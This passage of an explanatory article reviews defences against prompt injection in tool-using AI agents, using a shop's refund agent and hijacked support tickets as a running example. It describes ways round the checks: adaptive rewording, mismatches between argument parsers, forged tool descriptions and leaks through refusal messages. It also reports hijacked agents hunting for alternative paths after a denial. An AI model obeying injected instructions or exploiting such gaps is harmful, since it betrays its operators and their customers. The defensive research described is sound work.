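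A match from a trained detector, like one from a phrase list, is therefore a reason to suspect the text, but finding no match doesn't show that the text is safe. If the shop let `issue_refund` run whenever a detector found nothing in the ticket, the honest customer in ticket 5513 would get the money without delay, but whoever wrote ticket 5512 would also get it after rewriting the directive to read like an ordinary complaint.

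## How do the checks perform when compared and combined?

Researchers have mostly tested detectors, budgets and trust rules separately and on different agents, so their results don't show which check would protect a given agent best. Aljumaily and colleagues compared prompt defences, detectors and gates on the same 13 tasks. Some of their results come from real language models and others from a simulation, and the two sets of results differ for detectors.

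### Two real models behind each defence

The real models were Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, two small open models. In each attack, the model read tool outputs that contained an injected instruction and had up to six turns to propose tool calls. Code then checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved. Each model was tested on 156 attacks per defence, all from a fixed set.

Three of the defences work on the prompt or the text. The first adds a warning to the prompt to resist injected instructions. The second, spotlighting, marks untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The third is a detector, which was the same model prompted to act as a classifier. The strongest of the four gates, the task-bound gate, permits only the actions the task needs and restricts outgoing calls after the agent has read confidential data. Each cell below gives the figure for the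 1.5B model first, then the figure for the 7B model.

| Defence | Model proposed the attacker's call | Attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% / 86% | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% / 55% | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% / 42% | 42% / 40% | 54% / 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% / 0% | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
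| Tool allow-list | 63% / 88% | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% / 81% | 10% / 21% | 73% / 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% / 81% | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
| Task-bound gate | 64% / 84% | 1.3% / 7.7% | 71% / 99% |
| Task-bound gate, spotlighting and detector | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

The models proposed the attacker's call about as often with the task-bound gate as without a defence, but few of those calls ran when the gate was in place. Spotlighting with a detector outperformed the gate on the 7B model, stopping every attack. However, these attackers never revised their text, which makes attacks much easier to detect.

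The task-bound gate also helped the smaller model with ordinary work. Without a gate, the model made unauthorised calls in 40% of runs that contained no attack. The gate blocked these calls, and the share of tasks completed rose from 50% to 71%. Adding spotlighting and the detector lowered that share to 44%.

### Where the simulation is doubtful

In the simulation, formulas replace the language model, so Aljumaily and colleagues could test more persistent attackers. One attacker gets up to 25 attempts and remembers which versions failed. Another controls the model completely, so the model obeys every time and tries every attack in the library.

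In the simulation, spotlighting with a detector let through 7% of attacks when the attacker tried one disguised injection and 100% when the attacker made 25 attempts. The other two defences that work on the prompt or the text also let through 100% over 25 attempts. But the simulation assumes that these defences weaken with each attempt, and results from real models don't support this assumption. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated from measured success rates that, over ten attempts, spotlighting with a detector would let through 38% of attacks on the 1.5B model and none on the 7B model. Those attacks were fixed, so the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues remain better evidence about attackers who rewrite their text.

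A separate measurement also contradicted the simulation's assumption that attacks fall on a scale of strength, with stronger ones succeeding more often. The 1.5B model followed 50% of injections presented as a requirement of the document's owner, but only 4% of supposedly stronger ones that imitated an urgent system notice.

The simulated results for gates depend less on these assumptions, because the worst case already has a model that always obeys. The table shows those results next to how many of the 33 attack variants each gate would let through.

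| Gate | Variants admitted | Attack success, 25 attempts | Attack success, compromised model | Mean harm (0 to 10), compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | 27 | 85% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 85% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 | 31% | 62% | 2.92 |
| Task-bound gate | 1 | 8% | 23% | 0.69 |

There is still little evidence from adaptive attacks on real agents behind such gates. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers had validated the gates it reviews only against fixed attacks. The result of its own adaptive test is "consistent with" gates being harder to beat than detectors, but does not establish that they are.

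### Careless and sound argument checks

Simple argument checks admit nine fewer variants than a tool allow-list, but in the simulation they gave no extra protection against a persistent attacker. The attacker needs only one passing variant per task, and the simple checks let at least one through on every task where the allow-list did. With the real models, simple and hardened checks performed about equally well because the models didn't try different ways of writing an argument. A test with fixed attacks can therefore make a simple check look as good as a hardened one.

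The variants work because the check and the tool interpret the same argument differently. For example, a check that inspects only the first address in a list misses the others, and one that looks at the end of a domain name can accept an outsider's domain as the company's. If a check compares a file path before the operating system resolves references to parent folders, the tool may open a different file from the one the check approved. At the coffee-machine shop, a €200 limit that applies only to numbers might not catch an amount sent as text.

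A sound check converts the argument into the form the tool will use, then compares the complete value with what the policy permits. It rejects any value it cannot interpret and passes the tool exactly the value it checked. Even so, this check tests only whether a value is acceptable in general. A task-bound gate also requires the value to fit the current task, so it can block an email to a colleague when the user asked only for a summary.

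The near-zero results for the task-bound gate are partly due to the study's design, because Aljumaily and colleagues used the same list of authorised actions in the gate and in the scoring. A real operator has to write that list and will leave things out. When each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, mean harm in the simulation rose from 0.69 to 1.62.

### Permitted actions with harmful content

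In the tests with real models, every attack that passed the task-bound gate targeted the same task, writing a status report about pressure readings. The agent was allowed to write the report, but the injected instruction made it write a false one. With the 7B model, 12 such attacks got through. If the 156 attacks were spread evenly over the 13 tasks, that is every attack on this task. The simulation also includes a permitted email with a phishing link in its body.

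Stricter argument checks would not prevent this, because the tool, the recipient and the file are all correct. Such attacks get low harm scores because the scale rates every file write at 3 out of 10, but a report that falsely describes the pressure in an industrial plant as normal could be far more dangerous than that.

### What happens after a refusal

When a gate blocks a call, it can let the agent try something else, pass the decision to a person or end the task. Another attempt often helps an agent that hasn't been hijacked, since it may have used a wrong address. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial. A hijacked agent will also look for another way to do what the attacker wants.

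*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) records each rejected call in the agent's context so that the agent doesn't repeat it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a mode in which a classifier, instead of the user, checks the coding agent's actions. If the agent keeps attempting blocked actions, the software eventually asks the user. That helps when the classifier is wrong, but it also means that an injected instruction can reach the user if the agent keeps trying to follow it.

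Asking a person works only if that person examines the request. Aljumaily and colleagues model this in their simulation with an assumed formula for h, the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful call:

```
h = 0.9 * max(0.3, 1 - 0.3 * L) * 0.93^k

L = average number of harmless approval requests per task
k = number of earlier attempts and approval requests
```

With an average of 0.57 harmless requests per task, the reviewer at first catches 75% of harmful calls. This falls to 36% after ten earlier requests and 17% after twenty. Even a reviewer who never tires and catches 90% of harmful requests would have a 93% chance of missing at least one of 25.

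In the simulation, human approval without a gate failed completely against a compromised model that kept sending requests. A cap on requests, after which code automatically refuses any more, limited the damage. "Severe" below means a severity of at least 8.

| Approval requests allowed per run | Runs with a severe action | Mean harm | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.25 | 95.4% |
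| 2 | 37.4% | 4.40 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 7.59 | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 9.80 | 99.5% |
| No cap | 100.0% | 10.00 | 99.5% |

With the task-bound gate in place, no severe action ran, with or without a cap. Requiring a person's approval for severe calls changed nothing, because the gate had already blocked all the harmful ones. When a person also reviewed lower-severity calls in tainted contexts, mean harm fell from 0.69 to 0.26, because the reviewer caught some of the false reports. A cap of one request reduced mean harm further, to 0.04, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only half a percentage point.

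### How carefully people review

Real reviewers may do much worse than the simulated one, which had a 90% catch rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier matched or outperformed human approval on every measure the company used. According to Hyrax's *claude code auto mode default august 14*, a secondary account of the data, testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and approving coding commands differs from approving refunds, but the gap between real and simulated reviewers is so large that the simulation could greatly overstate the benefits of approval.

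*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with coding agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had allowed actions without prompts, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script permits everything in the script.

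*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that an "always allow" button reduces prompts by permanently widening what the agent may do. It is better to ask fewer questions, each about a larger decision. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of individual prompts but rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they examined the plans more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, similarly suggests having agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. For ticket 5512, the approval request should state that the staff member asked the agent only to "deal with" the ticket, that the proposed action is a €180 refund, and that the shop has no record of a returned machine.

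### DASGuard combines source, detector and impact

*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of evidence in a defence called DASGuard, which protects agents that save files and reuse them later. An attacker can spread an instruction to such an agent over several harmless-looking steps. In one example, a project note requires a diagnostic section in every release report, and a later configuration file defines that section as a copy of the user's private notes. When the user asks for a report, the agent may publish the private notes.

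DASGuard checks each file operation or tool call before it takes effect. It scores each passage with a detector and creates a finding if the passage looks like an instruction. The `clip` function keeps each total between 0 and 1.

```
D(s)    = max( rule match, similarity to known examples,
               match with earlier findings )

Attr(f) = clip( w_source + w_destination + w_role + w_authorisation )

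Risk(f) = clip( evidence from Attr(f) + evidence from the detector
                + evidence from the current operation )

Block      if f reaches a protected target without authorisation
Keep       if trusted text clearly authorises f
Sanitise   if Risk(f) >= threshold and the source is not trusted
Keep       otherwise
```

DASGuard applies the first condition that fits. It blocks any protected target that lacks authorisation, however low the risk score is. Protected targets include actions that affect the outside world and changes to the agent's own instructions. A language model may review ambiguous cases but can't override a block on these targets. The risk score matters only for less critical changes, where DASGuard can remove a suspicious passage and save the rest of the file.

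Tan and colleagues tested DASGuard with GPT-5.4 on ClawTrojan, their own benchmark with 339 multi-step attacks. The second column below counts individual malicious steps, and the third counts attacks in which every malicious step succeeded.

| Defence | Malicious steps that succeeded | Complete attacks that succeeded | Harmless steps wrongly blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
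| PromptShield-8B, a trained detector | 88.7% | 77.9% | 3.3% |
| CaMeL, adapted to this setting | 74.3% | 52.5% | 5.4% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% | 5.9% | 13.0% |
| DASGuard without source labels | 92.7% | 82.6% | Not reported |

Tan and colleagues found that DASGuard was almost useless without source labels, even though its detector still worked. Removing its record of earlier findings instead raised the success rate of malicious steps only from 15.8% to 20.1%. These results support basing decisions mainly on where text came from.

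However, the labels depend partly on the detector. DASGuard labels a workspace file "clean" unless it overlaps with an earlier finding, so a planted instruction that the detector misses is labeled "clean", a better label than untrusted text gets. Tan and colleagues did not test attacks designed to exploit this. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain because the benchmark has only 92 harmless steps, and a language model judged the outcomes.

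### Support tickets behind a combined gate

The shop can combine its three tests without letting any of them weaken another. Each test returns ALLOW, ASK or REFUSE, and the gate takes the strictest result.

```
ALLOW < ASK < REFUSE

trust   = trust_check(call, task, context)
limit   = REFUSE if cost(call) > budget.points else ALLOW
pattern = ASK if is_refund(call) and matches(ticket) else ALLOW

decision = max(trust, limit, pattern)

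if decision == ASK and budget.requests == 0:
    decision = REFUSE
```

For a refund, the trust check first verifies the fixed limits. The amount must match the order records, and the money must go back to the account that paid. It then returns ALLOW if the staff member requested this particular refund or the warehouse has recorded the return of a broken machine, and ASK otherwise. As before, it allows replies after any ticket.

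Each ticket starts with 250 points and one approval request. A refund uses one point per euro and a reply uses 20. Calls in a tainted context no longer use double points, because the trust check already accounts for taint. Calls that a person approves use points as usual.

| Proposed call | Trust and authorisation | Budget | String filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 5512: refund €180, no record of a return | ASK | ALLOW | ASK or ALLOW, depending on the wording | A person decides |
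| Ticket 5512: refund €100 after the person has declined | ASK | ALLOW | ASK or ALLOW | Refused, no requests left |
| Ticket 5513: refund €180, broken machine returned | ALLOW | ALLOW | ALLOW | Runs |
| The same refund, but the ticket quotes a suspicious email | ALLOW | ALLOW | ASK | A person decides |
| Ticket 5513: a fourth reply after the refund | ALLOW | REFUSE | ALLOW | Refused |
| Ticket 5512: a reply that promises €5,000 | ALLOW | ALLOW | ALLOW | Runs |

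The trust and authorisation checks should come first because nobody at the shop decided on the refund in ticket 5512, and rewording the ticket can't change that. The budget then limits repetition, such as a stream of replies, but leftover points can't authorise a refund. The string filter can refer a refund to a person but can't approve one. If the attacker avoids every phrase on the list, the result is the same as it would be without the filter.

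*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) uses the same principle in a gate with four layers. Any layer can refuse a call, and no other layer can override that refusal. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends a similar sequence that applies absolute prohibitions first, then approves low-risk actions automatically, and refers everything else to a person.

Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation also supports using detectors only as an extra restriction. When they added spotlighting and a detector to the task-bound gate, the success rate of single disguised attacks fell from 3.9% to 0.3%, but the rate against a compromised model stayed at 23.1%. They also show the danger of relaxing one check because another exists. With hardened argument checks in place, they raised the severity threshold for mandatory human review from 8 to 10 and relied on taint tracking to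 catch the rest. When taint tracking failed completely, severe actions occurred in 7.7% of runs instead of 1.7%.

The promise of €5,000 still gets through. A person could review replies written in a tainted context, but every ticket taints the context, so the shop would have to review them all. The simulation's lower workload of 0.57 requests per task assumes that only 40% of harmless tasks involve untrusted text. The shop could instead require approved templates for replies about money and let the agent write other replies freely, but code would then have to recognise which replies are about money, with the usual weaknesses of a text filter.

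### False tool descriptions

The combined gate works only if it has correct information about each tool. If a supplier describes its payment tool as read-only and the shop copies that description into its settings, the gate may treat a payment as harmless. The attacker then doesn't need to get past any check. RATION had a related weakness, because every successful adaptive attack on it used a tool's description.

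*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) examines a gate that hides dangerous tools from the agent. Developers declare what each tool needs, what it achieves, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. The gate finds the lowest-cost sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal, and shows a dangerous tool only when that sequence includes it and the required authorisation is present.

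Attacks that changed only a tool's risk level succeeded in 25% of cases. Attacks that falsified both what the tool needs and what it achieves succeeded every time, because the gate then treated the dangerous tool as a shortcut to the user's goal. Which field matters most depends on the gate. In the shop's version, a false "low impact" label would be enough to let refunds skip the trust check.

Iyer and Babu's defence, ContractGuard, adds three checks:

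1. It rejects descriptions without a trusted signature.
2. It compares signed descriptions with a protected reference copy.
3. It compares what a tool does at run time with its description and discards undeclared effects.

An exhaustive search covered all 256 combinations of changes in the attack model on each of eight dangerous tools. With only the first one or two checks, attacks succeeded on seven of the tools, and the eighth was a tool the agent could legitimately use. With all three checks, no attack succeeded. Tests with six commercially hosted models gave the same result. An early version of ContractGuard failed in this search because an attacker could keep the trusted signature and delete the authorisation requirement.

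This guarantee holds only if an attacker can't change the reference copy. It also comes from a simplified environment in which ContractGuard can discard an unwanted effect. In practice, code can delete a false authorisation record but can't take back a payment already sent.

Before deployment, AgenTRIM runs each tool in a controlled environment and writes a new description based on the observed behaviour, so it doesn't need a description that somebody has already verified. In tests, this reduced the success rate of attacks with instructions hidden in tool descriptions to 0%. But a tool can behave well in the controlled environment and differently later, so the shop would still need a check at run time.

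### What a refusal gives away

A blocked call can still leak information. Chinaei calls one version of this causality laundering. In the paper's example, an injected instruction makes an agent try to open a protected password file. The gate blocks the call, but the error message shows that the file exists. The agent then emails that fact to the attacker. Ordinary taint tracking does not flag the email because the agent never read the file.

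At the shop, a planted instruction could make the agent request refunds for a series of guessed order numbers. If the gate returns "belongs to another customer" for some and "no such order" for others, the agent can send the attacker a list of real order numbers through `reply_to_customer`.

Chinaei's gate, the Agentic Reference Monitor, records every refused call and links it to the agent's next call. If the gate finds such a link, it refuses that call too. It stopped the password-file attack and two attacks that hid the origin of data, while a simpler gate missed all three. Each decision took less than a millisecond. But Chinaei built these three scenarios to show how the gates differ and did not measure false alarms.

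Chinaei acknowledges that the rule is crude. It can block a harmless call that follows a refusal, and it can miss a leak that comes several steps later. Taken literally, the published algorithm would also block every call after the first refusal for the rest of the session, because each refusal marks the next call as suspect.

The shop can prevent much of the leak more simply by returning the same message for every refused refund and keeping the real reason in a log for staff. It should also check trust before it looks up the order, so an unauthorised request gets the same answer whether or not the order exists. The drawback is that a legitimate request with a mistyped order number gets that same message, so a staff member has to find the mistake in the log.
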